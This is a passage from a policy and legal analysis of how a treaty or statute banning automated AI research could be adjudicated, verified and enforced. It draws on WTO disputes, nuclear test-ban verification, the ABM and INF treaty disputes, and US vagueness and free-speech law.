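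*Supplying Compliance* (Brewster and Chilton, 2014) found that the best predictor of whether the United States obeys rulings against it was which branch of government had to act. The United States was much more likely to comply, and complied sooner, when the executive could make the change without Congress. It would therefore be more likely to comply with rulings under a treaty that let an agency tighten its rules in response than under one that required a new statute each time.

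Disputes also take longer than the official time limits. China complained about Turkish restrictions on its electric vehicles in October 2024, and the panel's report came out in July 2026, about 21 months later. By late November the two governments had asked for more time before the members considered it.

### The loss of the Appellate Body

Most WTO members no longer have a working appeals process because the United States has blocked appointments to the Appellate Body. The United States mainly objects that the judges created obligations that governments had never accepted.

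The argument over "zeroing" is the best-known example. A government can impose extra duties on goods that a foreign company "dumps", which means selling them abroad for less than at home. Suppose a company sells a machine for $100 at home, and sells one in the United States for $90 and another for $110. The differences cancel out, so on average there is no dumping. American officials would count the $10 shortfall on the first sale but treat the $10 surplus on the second as zero, which produced dumping of $10 on $200 of sales, or 5%. The WTO's agreement did not mention zeroing by name, but the Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against it, relying on broader wording such as the requirement for a "fair comparison".

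In December 2007 a panel sided with the United States and declined to follow those rulings. The Appellate Body overturned the panel's decision the following April and insisted that panels should normally follow earlier appeals. The United States objected that nobody had given the Appellate Body the power to set binding precedents, and it saw each new one as another rule that Congress had never approved. Yet consistent precedent makes a standard predictable, as it did for the landlords who had to work out what "habitable" meant.

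The judges had some excuse, because negotiators often choose vague words when they can't agree on precise ones, and an adjudicator still has to decide the case. The WTO's members could have corrected the judges by adopting a binding interpretation of the agreements, which takes a three-quarters majority, but they have never used this power. The United States also complained that appeals took longer than 90 days and that judges finished cases after their terms had ended. Many governments agreed with parts of the US criticism but not with shutting the system down in response.

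Appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body need consensus, so a single government can block them. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges expired, leaving too few to hear an appeal. The WTO recorded that at the November 2026 meeting, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats. The United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019.

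With the court empty, a losing government can block a panel's ruling indefinitely by appealing it, because the members can't adopt the ruling while an appeal is pending and nobody can hear the appeal. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void". The United States did this in January 2023, a month after panels ruled against its tariffs on steel and aluminium. It had defended the tariffs on grounds of national security, arguing that only the United States could judge its own essential security interests. Governments would almost certainly make the same argument about advanced AI.

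Some members have set up a replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to three arbitrators from an agreed list, who aim to decide within 90 days. The arbitrators in the first appeal, about Colombian duties on frozen chips, met that target in 2022. *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* (Pauwelyn, 2023) describes the procedure and its innovations.

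Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants, counting the European Union as one, or 61 counting its 27 countries separately. China, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to the MPIA, but the United States and India do not. In October 2025, when it had slightly fewer members, the MPIA covered 59.5% of world trade, according to Alchempro's *EU welcomes Vietnam to WTO's alternative arbitration arrangement* (2025). Pelc, in *Can International Institutions Bypass Spoiler Members?*, finds that governments joined mainly to be able to bring challenges.

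A court that only some countries accept is useful for trade, because two members gain from settling their dispute even if the United States stays out. It would be much less useful for a research ban, since most of the leading laboratories are American. The WTO also seems unlikely to recover soon. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain inoperative for years, and Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the prospects for agreement in October's reform talks as poor.

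### Slow disputes and fast technology

Even a tribunal that works well might be too slow for AI. By METR's measure, the length of task that AI models can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. If that trend held, it would double five times during an 18-month dispute. Models that could complete tasks that take a skilled person one day when a government complained would be able to complete tasks that take 32 working days by the time the tribunal ruled.

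Eighteen months would be quick. A WTO dispute would take about 31 months to reach retaliation if everyone used the maximum time in the table and there was no compliance review. The whaling case took 46 months, in which the trend would double agents' time horizon almost 13 times, a factor of about 7,000. Nobody should trust the trend that far ahead, and a longer time horizon doesn't make research proportionally faster. But laboratories would learn little about the agents of 2030 from a ruling on those of 2026.

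The delay matters less for questions about the past, since a tribunal can still decide in 2028 whether agents devised a training algorithm in 2026, provided that the laboratory kept its logs. The greater problem is that WTO rulings normally require the loser to change only its future conduct, not to pay for the harm it has already done. A government could therefore let its laboratories carry on throughout the dispute and, if it lost, stop at the last deadline. A laboratory working at twice the normal pace would make three years' progress during an 18-month case, and a ruling could not remove the knowledge it had gained.

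A bright-line rule would shorten some disputes. If Japan's exemption had allowed it to kill ten whales a year, the court would have had to do little more than count the kills. But Japan could still have contested the court's jurisdiction, as it did. A government accused of exceeding a computing limit could also refuse to hand over its records.

### Faster tribunals

The ICJ can order provisional measures before it reaches a final decision if a claim is plausible, the court appears to have jurisdiction, and there is an urgent risk of irreparable harm. These conditions suit a research ban, where the feared harm is irreversible. A court could pause a project while the parties argued about what "greatly accelerate" meant.

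The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea did something similar in 1999. Japan had started an "experimental" programme, which it described as research, to catch southern bluefin tuna beyond its ordinary quota. On 30 July, Australia and New Zealand asked the tribunal for an order. Four weeks later it told the three countries not to fish experimentally unless the others agreed or the catch counted against their quotas. On METR's trend, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by only about a fifth in that time. The following year, a separate panel decided that it had no jurisdiction over the main dispute and cancelled the order.

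Governments may disobey an international court even when it rules quickly. In March 1999 Germany asked the ICJ to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The court issued an order within about a day, and Arizona executed him anyway. In March 2022, less than three weeks after Ukraine applied, the court ordered Russia to suspend its invasion, and Russia ignored the order.

Sports arbitrators are fast and widely obeyed. Since 1996 the Court of Arbitration for Sport has sent a temporary panel to each Olympic Games. The panel aims to decide disputes within 24 hours. Its arbitrators are on site, and athletes agree to its authority when they enter. The organisers carry out its decisions by letting an athlete compete or keeping them out.

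Even there, the quick decision often settles only what happens until the full case is decided. In February 2022, about a day after the hearing, the panel let the Russian skater Kamila Valieva compete in Beijing despite a positive drug test. The court did not decide the doping case itself until January 2024, when it banned her for four years and annulled her results, but the competition could not be rerun for the other skaters.

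A treaty could keep specialists on call in the same way and let them pause a project for 30 days while they examined it. Enforcing the pause would require the kind of control that Olympic organisers have over who competes. A regulator that licensed large data centres would have some of that control, but an international panel would have it only if the government hosting the laboratory was willing to suspend the licence.

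## How have arms control treaties fared without a court?

Australia could take Japan to court, but the nuclear weapons treaties that the United States and the Soviet Union signed during the Cold War gave no court any role. Each government interpreted the text for itself, watched the other with satellites and seismometers, and complained if it suspected a violation. An agreement between the United States and China on AI research would probably work similarly.

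Governments in this position can disagree about what a treaty's words mean or what the other side has done. A 55 mph speed limit prevents most arguments about meaning, but a driver and a police officer can still disagree about how fast the car was going.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the number came from bargaining. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. His secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then raised it to 150 because the defence secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismometers could have monitored any of these limits, and the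 Americans most likely chose 150 because it interfered least with their own weapons programme. The limit did not take effect until 1976, and in the meantime the Americans tested designs at two to seven times that yield.

To estimate the size, or yield, of a Soviet test, American scientists measured the seismic waves that reached stations outside the Soviet Union and converted them into a magnitude, as they would for an earthquake. They then worked backwards to the yield with a formula derived from explosions of known size:

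magnitude = *A* + *B* × log(yield) + site correction

*A* and *B* are constants. Many of the known explosions took place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the energy. The cold, solid rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. The site correction allows for this. Without one, the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for a 1965 test in Alaska whose actual yield was 80 kilotons.

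Because the scale is logarithmic, a small error in the correction multiplies the estimated yield. Suppose *B* is 0.75 and the right correction for Kazakhstan is 0.3. A 150-kiloton test would look like 377 kilotons with no correction and 238 with half the right correction. In 1977 an Air Force scientific panel agreed that Soviet tests needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to make sure it didn't underestimate their yields. Legal tests near the limit could therefore look like violations.

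Measurements also varied at random. The government said its method was accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon witness told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been 300. This was possible but unlikely, because a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less only about once in 40 times, and two such tests would both do so about once in 1,600. A government that planned to cheat could not count on errors in its favour, since a 300-kiloton test was as likely to measure over 600 as under 150.

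The Reagan administration nevertheless repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to Hafemeister's *Presidential Report to the Congress*, six American agencies split three to three over the charge in 1987, and Reagan broke the tie. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published its own review, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, in 1988. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, but so did about as many American tests measured by the same method. If both countries tested close to the limit, measurement error was bound to put some estimates above it.

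The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* sets out the sceptics' view that the factor-of-two uncertainty made the limit practically unverifiable. However, scientists could reduce the random part of the error to a factor of 1.5 by combining measurements of three kinds of seismic wave, each accurate to a factor of two. To correct the bias, they needed data on Soviet explosions of known yield. The treaty required both sides to exchange such data, but only after ratification, and some American senators opposed ratification because the measurements were too uncertain.

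Reagan wanted to use an on-site method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower a cable down a hole about ten metres from the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushes it. The administration expected it to be accurate to within a factor of 1.3. In 1988 the two countries tried it at each other's test sites. In Nevada, with Soviet scientists watching, CORRTEX reportedly measured 155 to 163 kilotons, an apparent American violation, while Soviet seismometers measured 140. The difference was within the expected error, and the American ambassador said neither side had a problem with the result.

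According to Hafemeister, the measurements in Kazakhstan and a proper correction for geology ended the dispute. President George H. W. Bush dropped the charge of "likely" violations in 1990, and the Senate approved the treaty that September with new verification rules.

Van der Vink and Paine argue that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. Neither was neutral, since Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for such a ban and van der Vink had directed the study for Congress. But Frank Gaffney, who opposed a ban and had just left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw CORRTEX's limitations as virtues. It could measure only tests that the host country announced, so time spent on it did not bring a complete ban closer.

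A limit on how much AI may speed up research would be harder to check than a limit on bomb yield. Seismologists could correct the bias in their estimates because governments had set off bombs of known yield. Nobody can run a laboratory at a known speedup to calibrate METR's methods, so a similar argument about AI could last much longer.

### The complete test ban and "zero yield"

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has no numerical limit. Each state promises not to set off test explosions of nuclear weapons or "any other nuclear explosion", but the treaty doesn't define an explosion. American negotiators thought a definition was unnecessary and probably problematic, according to the State Department's commentary on *Article I*, which President Clinton sent to the Senate with his *Letter of Transmittal* (1997).

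The Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) reports that the United States wanted the ban to allow explosions equal to up to 1.8 kg of TNT, Britain 40 to 50 kg, Russia 10 tons, and France reportedly 100 to 300 tons. The highest figure was more than 160,000 times the lowest. China officially opposed any threshold. In August 1995 France gave up its demand, and a day later Clinton committed the United States to a "true zero yield" ban. The other powers would not accept the American limit, so the alternative to zero was a much higher threshold.

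*U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that the negotiators all understood the ban to cover explosions that produce a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction. The American commentary lists examples of work that remains legal, including experiments that stay below that threshold. Zero yield doesn't rule out every release of nuclear energy, since reactors release it too. An undefined word can have a fairly clear meaning if negotiators share a scientific vocabulary and keep a record of what they agreed. AI researchers don't yet share such an understanding of "automated research".

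The negotiators also rejected a ban on preparing for a test, partly because preparations were too hard to define and too costly to verify. A ban on AI research would similarly have to regulate activity well before any dangerous event.

Zero is a clear limit but the hardest to monitor. The treaty's network of more than 300 stations has detected all six North Korean tests and can detect explosions of about 500 tons or more anywhere. In 2020 the State Department concluded that some Russian experiments had produced a nuclear yield. In a passage quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), it admitted that it did not know how many supercritical experiments, if any, Russia had conducted in 2019. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Claims of Illegal Russian Nuclear Testing* had objected to an earlier version of the charge because American officials didn't state how confident they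 were or whether their intelligence agencies agreed.

In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, citing a seismic event of magnitude 2.75. China denied it. The organisation that runs the monitoring network had recorded two events 12 seconds apart, both far smaller than a 500-ton explosion, but could not tell what caused them. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, could neither confirm nor refute the charge. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* points out that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report did not mention any such test.

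If the treaty were in force, inspectors could visit the site. But 44 named states must ratify it first, and *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) lists nine that have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an on-site inspection in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026). Governments are also still improving how they detect tests. In September the United States set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026).

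An accusation that nobody can check may still weaken the ban on nuclear tests. President Trump announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. SpaceWar quotes an American official who said that the comparison would be with China or Russia. The size of American tests could therefore depend on how large the United States suspects its rivals' tests are.

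### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It prohibited both countries from developing, testing or deploying such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. In an attached statement, they agreed to discuss specific limits on any future defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

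By 1985 President Reagan wanted a missile shield, partly based in space, that would use such technologies. That October his national security adviser announced that the treaty allowed the United States to develop and test them. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, pointed out that the treaty described a missile defence as "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. On his "broad" reading, the ban on development and testing applied only to those technologies. Supporters of the older, narrow reading, including Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, replied that "currently" showed the list was only an illustration.

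Congress did more than the Soviet Union to stop the broad reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating records and the Senate's debates and concluded in 1987 that neither supported it. Congress then refused to fund tests that depended on the broad reading, which settled the dispute in practice. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993, and the United States left the treaty in 2002. China's legislature is unlikely to overrule its government in this way, so vague wording in an AI treaty might restrain American laboratories more than Chinese ones.

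Even under the narrow reading, the treaty still allowed laboratory research. Smith had told the Senate in 1972 that the ban on development began when a country tested a prototype in the field, which the other side could hope to observe. AI research has no equivalent stage, because a company can invent, test and use an algorithm inside the same data centre.

The treaty sent disputes to a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials from both countries met in private at least twice a year. The commission could not rule against either side, but it handled some routine questions about compliance well. In 1975 the Americans complained that the Soviet Union had used an air-defence radar during missile tests, possibly in breach of the treaty, and the practice soon stopped. The commission later worked out more detailed rules on when equipment counted as having been tested for missile defence.

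It failed over a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which American satellites spotted in 1983. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along a country's borders and facing outward. This one was hundreds of kilometres inside the country and faced across Siberia. Both sides knew where the radar was, but the Soviet Union claimed that it was for tracking objects in space, a purpose the treaty exempted. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty. Hafemeister calls it a clear-cut violation, though he says it would not have helped significantly in shooting down American missiles. A laboratory could make a similar claim about the purpose of the safety research in case D, and inspectors would have no physical evidence like the radar's location to check the claim against.

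### The 500-kilometre limit

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. By May 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty.

The two sides settled most early disputes. After talks in a joint commission, the Soviet Union changed how it transported missiles. For ten days in March 1990 it refused to let American inspectors X-ray missiles leaving a factory, but it relented once the inspectors changed their procedures. A harder dispute concerned the word "its". The treaty required each country to eliminate "its" missiles, but the Soviet Union had transferred 72 short-range missiles to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria before the treaty took effect. The United States called this a probable violation.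 American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they didn't want to discuss missiles that the United States controlled jointly with West Germany.

In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile banned by the INF Treaty, which it later identified as the 9M729. Russia said the missile could fly only 480 km. American officials said Russia had tested it well beyond 500 km, but they did not publish their full evidence. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the Americans had no right to examine the missile. Meetings of the joint commission in 2016 and 2017 did not resolve the dispute. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign officers the missile's container, but they could not determine the missile's range from its container. NATO supported the American finding, Russia continued to deny it, and the United States left the treaty that August.

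The two governments needed a method they both accepted for establishing how far the missile could fly. More precise wording would not have helped, because both knew exactly what 500 km meant. The dispute over 150 kilotons ended because the Soviet Union allowed measurements at its test site and the United States was willing to revise its estimates.

### Checking a ban on AI research

A precise definition of automated research would likewise be of little use if inspectors could not see what laboratories were doing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms that might help. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for monitoring organisations that have declared themselves, five for checking how those organisations use chips, and three for preventing the spread of dangerous models and knowledge. Scher, who works at MIRI, deliberately leaves open which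 research would be illegal, but some mechanisms depend on that definition far more than others, as these examples show.

| Mechanism | Under a vague ban | Under a precise ban |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Useful: people can describe the work and let officials judge it | Staff also know what to report |
| Auditors inside laboratories | Useful, if they can ask an authority for rulings | Different auditors are more likely to agree |
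| Approval of research plans in advance | Useful: officials decide about each plan | Officials can decide faster |
| Signed statements that no banned research is under way | Weak: honest staff can't be sure what they are signing | False statements are easier to prove |
| Automated review of code | Depends on trusting an AI system's judgment | Software can look for specified methods |
| Automated monitoring of chips | Weak: the same activity may be legal or illegal | Strongest if the ban covers something simple, such as all new training |
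| Chips that run only approved models | Needs a list of models, whatever the ban says | The same |

MIRI's draft treaty relies on several mechanisms that can still work when the wording is vague. Article IX suggests that officials interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. These mechanisms suit Article VIII, whose categories officials can revise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also expect whistleblowers and interviews to help verify many kinds of claim.

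However, these methods depend on people, and automated research needs fewer of them. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research, which is few enough to monitor. Once AI systems can do most of the work, a secret project may need only chips and a capable model, leaving hardly anyone to interview. For declared laboratories, Scher prefers automated monitoring, which could protect trade secrets by passing only suspicious cases to human inspectors. Automated monitoring favors precise definitions. An AI reviewer could also apply a broad standard, but rival governments would then have to trust the same system's judgment.

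Inspectors would also find it hard to detect small experiments. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations needed less computing capacity than eight of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. In total computation, that is around 10²¹ operations, which eight chips running at 400 trillion operations per second each would complete in less than four days. Article IV of the draft treaty exempts training runs of up to ten times that amount from oversight. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small.

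In case C, a precise ban could make the new algorithm clearly illegal without making the agents' first experiments easier to detect. Inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the work later. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers must also test them in bigger, more visible runs. Scher particularly recommends that inspectors check the code of large training runs for unfamiliar methods.

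Scher warns that governments could use such monitoring for political repression or surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. Governments may also be reluctant to use the inspection rights they have. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. No government has ever made such a demand. A government that did might reveal its intelligence sources, find nothing and face a demand in return.

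Routine inspection doesn't require anyone to make an accusation. The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, whether or not it suspects the operator of anything. Permanent auditors could work in AI laboratories in the same way, but they would see only the laboratories that governments had declared.

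## Is it fair and lawful to punish people under a vague research ban?

Even if inspectors establish what a laboratory did, a government that wants to imprison someone for it must show that the law gave fair warning. Montana's speed law failed that test. The Sanders-Casar bill sets a maximum of 20 years in prison, and its bans cover systems that can "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office compares this penalty with existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But while people who build a nuclear weapon know what they are building, an engineer who helps train a model may not learn until later how much it speeds up research, and even then may not know whether a court would decide that it "greatly" accelerates it.

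### Fair notice

The US Constitution forbids the federal government to take away anyone's liberty "without due process of law". Judges have long held that a criminal law can be too vague to meet this requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *The Void-for-Vagueness Doctrine in Criminal Law* (2025), a briefing for legislators, gives two reasons. Ordinary people must be able to understand what the law prohibits, and police and prosecutors need enough guidance to stop them punishing whomever they dislike. The Supreme Court considers the second reason more important. For example, it struck down a Chicago law against remaining in one place "with no apparent purpose" because the law let each police officer decide which purposes were apparent.

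The leading modern decision is the Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (2015). Samuel Johnson pleaded guilty to possessing a gun as a convicted felon, an offence that normally carried up to 10 years in prison. A federal law raised the sentence to at least 15 years for anyone with three earlier convictions for a "violent felony". The law listed burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, then added any other crime that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Prosecutors argued that this residual clause covered one of Johnson's earlier crimes, possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

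Under earlier rulings, judges could not consider what Johnson had done with the shotgun. They had to picture the "ordinary case" of the crime and estimate how dangerous it was. An ordinary attempted burglary might end in a violent chase, or with the burglar running away when the householder shouts from a window. Judges then had to decide how much risk was "serious" by comparing the crime with the four listed ones, which also vary widely in risk. The justices thought that either uncertainty might be tolerable alone, but that the two together left judges guessing. The court had tried to explain the clause four times since 2007 without finding a test that worked for the next case, and lower courts disagreed even about which facts mattered.

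The government replied that the clause obviously covered some crimes, but the court held that this was not enough to save it. The court had once struck down a law against "unjust or unreasonable" grocery prices, although charging a thousand dollars for a pound of sugar would clearly have been unreasonable.

But the court saw no problem with applying broad phrases such as "substantial risk", which appear in dozens of criminal laws, to what a defendant actually did. It quoted *Nash v. United States*, a 1913 antitrust case in which it had accepted that sometimes "a man's fate depends on his estimating rightly" a matter of degree. The antitrust law in that case bans agreements "in restraint of trade" and now carries up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors mostly bring criminal charges under it for a few well-understood offences, such as price-fixing, and leave doubtful cases to civil courts.

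### What a guilty mind can cure

Legislators can reduce the problem by requiring prosecutors to prove what the defendant knew. The defendant in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) sold "bath salts", powders with effects like cocaine's. Chemists can alter a banned drug slightly to escape a list, so Congress also banned drugs that are "substantially similar" to listed ones. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove either that McFadden knew the law controlled his powders, or that he knew which substance he was selling and the features that made it similar. It added that this requirement eased any concern about vagueness.

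*Vagueness as Impossibility*, an article in the Texas Law Review, objects that such requirements may do nothing to cure vagueness, because a defendant can know every relevant fact about their conduct and still not know that a vague law forbids it. In case C, the engineer who approves the merge knows that agents invented the new algorithm and how much faster it makes training, but can't tell from those facts whether the improvement is "great".

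Requiring only recklessness, as the Sanders-Casar bill does, helps even less. It protects people who had no reason to suspect that their work might be banned, but not those who knew the facts and were unsure what the law meant. Requiring knowledge would work better if the knowledge had to be of something definite, such as a regulator's order not to use a particular model, because an executive who ignored the order could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the charge.

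### "Greatly accelerate" in court

A prosecutor defending the Sanders-Casar clause would stress that it applies to real systems. A jury could use records and expert witnesses to examine what a model did in the laboratory, and would not have to imagine an ordinary model. The defendants would be large companies with good lawyers, not people stopped on the street. Courts presume that acts of Congress are valid and try to read a vague law narrowly before striking it down. The Congressional Research Service also notes that the Supreme Court thinks it fair for people who deliberately go close to a line to bear the risk of crossing it.

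The defence would answer that the clause combines the same two uncertainties as the clause in *Johnson*. There is no agreed way to measure how much AI accelerates research, as METR's wide range of estimates showed, and the bill doesn't specify how much acceleration is too much. The clause also concerns a system's "capacity", so a jury might have to consider what a model could do in a laboratory that used it differently.

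A 1914 Supreme Court decision also helps the defence. Kentucky had punished companies that combined to sell goods above their "real value", which its courts took to mean the price in a normal market without the combination. The Supreme Court held that no business could reliably work out a price in an imaginary market. Measuring how much AI has accelerated research likewise requires a comparison with the research the same laboratory would have done without AI. Legislators could avoid this objection by naming a real baseline, such as the laboratory's own pace in 2024.

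A comparable phrase appears in a drug law that covers substances "substantially similar" to banned ones. A federal court refused to apply that law in one case because scientists had no consensus on whether the defendants' substance was chemically similar to a banned one. The law remained in force, and prosecutors continued to use it in clearer cases.

"Greatly accelerate" would probably fare the same way. A court might well uphold the phrase against a laboratory whose agents had made progress many times faster, but a company whose agents had roughly doubled the pace would have the better argument that the phrase is too vague. Judges would have particular reason to worry about selective enforcement. If today's models already qualify, as the sponsors' words suggest, every leading laboratory would be breaking the law and prosecutors could choose which of these rivals to charge.

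The length of the prison sentence also matters. Rice's *Reforming Variable Vagueness* describes a 1982 Supreme Court decision that told judges to review criminal laws more strictly than civil and economic ones. Courts would be more likely to uphold the same wording if it decided only whether a company could keep a licence.

### Who may fill in the words

Congress could leave the definition to a regulator, but it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This requirement is easy to meet. The Supreme Court struck down two delegations in 1935 and has upheld almost every one since, including a telephone subsidy programme in 2025. In 1991 it even let officials add to the criminal law, upholding the Attorney General's power to ban a new drug temporarily to avoid an imminent danger to the public. Congress could plausibly give an agency similar power over methods of AI research.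 However, the court expects clear words from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic and political importance, so an existing agency would have trouble claiming such a power under an old law.

The Supreme Court made a larger change in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Herring fishermen had challenged a rule that made them pay for government-approved monitors on their boats. The lower courts had upheld it under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, which required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* and held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, though they may consider the agency's view.

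*Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for legislators by Cavello, Garcia and colleagues (2026), goes too far in concluding that Congress can no longer leave such definitions to agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that a law can still give an agency discretion. Judges then check that the agency stayed within its limits and gave good reasons. *Chevron's Legacy (2025)*, published by the Harvard Law Review, adds that a law may give this discretion without saying so explicitly, though judges will disagree about the best reading of a given law.

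Suppose Congress bans systems that "greatly accelerate" AI research and only tells a department to enforce the ban. The department issues a regulation defining the phrase as a doubling of the pace of progress, and a laboratory sues. A judge who thinks the best reading is a tenfold increase must reject the regulation, even if it is sensible. If Congress had instead written that the phrase "has the meaning the Secretary gives it by regulation" and listed the factors to consider, the judge would mainly ask whether the Secretary had considered them and explained the choice.

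Judges still defer to agencies on facts. If the department found that a laboratory's progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, a court would normally accept the figure as long as substantial evidence supported it. The court would decide whether a 1.9-fold increase is "great", unless Congress had clearly given the department that decision. A regulator without that authority would therefore do well to focus on measurement.

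An agency's opinion can still persuade a judge, and the Supreme Court has said it is more persuasive if the agency formed it soon after the law passed and has kept to it since. A new AI regulator would know least at the beginning, though, and a good one would revise its definition as the technology changed. If it did so as often as Anthropic has revised its threshold, it would look inconsistent in court, even if each revision was an improvement.

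Regulations can also protect a law from a vagueness challenge, because they tell people what the law means before anyone is prosecuted. *Vagueness as Impossibility* calls this contradictory, since courts object to vague laws largely because they give officials too much power, and officials write the regulations. The contradiction is real, but a published definition still gives notice and binds the prosecutor as well as the laboratory.

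The European Union handles this more formally. Its legislators can let the European Commission change "non-essential" parts of a law through delegated acts, which the European Parliament or the member governments can block. The Commission can adjust the AI Act's computing threshold this way. It also publishes guidelines, and in 2025 it suggested 10²³ operations as one sign that a model counts as general-purpose. These guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice, which makes the final decision on what the law means. A definition of automated research would probably be an essential part of a ban, so European legislators would have to write at least the core of the definition themselves. Developers of general-purpose models who violate the AI Act face fines, not prison, which makes some uncertainty easier to tolerate.

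### Is research a kind of speech?

A ban on research also raises a free-speech objection. In 1979 the American government sued a magazine, *The Progressive*, to stop it from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The judge blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. Six months later a newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No appeals court decided whether the order was constitutional.

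The second case was *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department classed it as a munition and told him he needed an export licence. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed by two votes to one that the licensing system was unconstitutional. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence and that applicants had no prompt way to challenge them in court. But the full appeals court withdrew the decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. The case is influential, but it left no binding appellate precedent.

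Supporters of a ban can reply that running an experiment is conduct. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who burned his draft card in protest, because the law helped keep the draft working and was not aimed at his message. An appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to software in 2001. It accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order targeted what the program did.

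This reply works well for the overnight tuning in case B, where nobody is trying to communicate anything. A limit on training compute would be even easier to defend. In case C, a law could stop the laboratory from using the new algorithm, but a law that stopped its researchers from describing the algorithm in a journal would be much harder to defend in court. Article VIII of MIRI's draft treaty would require such a restriction, because states would have to prevent people from teaching or publishing banned research. If the United States joined such a treaty, its courts could refuse to enforce that part.

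Opponents can argue that even a ban on experiments targets knowledge. Governments restrict experiments on patients and animals because the experiment itself can do harm, but the danger in AI research often lies in what a laboratory learns. The Supreme Court has described the creation of information as speech, but it has never decided whether scientists have a constitutional right to do experiments. Most of a research ban could probably be defended as a regulation of conduct, though less of it could be if legislators justified the ban as a way to keep ideas from spreading.

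The speech objection also makes vague wording riskier. The Supreme Court called its standards for vagueness "strict in the area of free expression" in a 1963 decision quoted in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia. A researcher who couldn't tell whether a paper assisted a banned project might decide not to write it.

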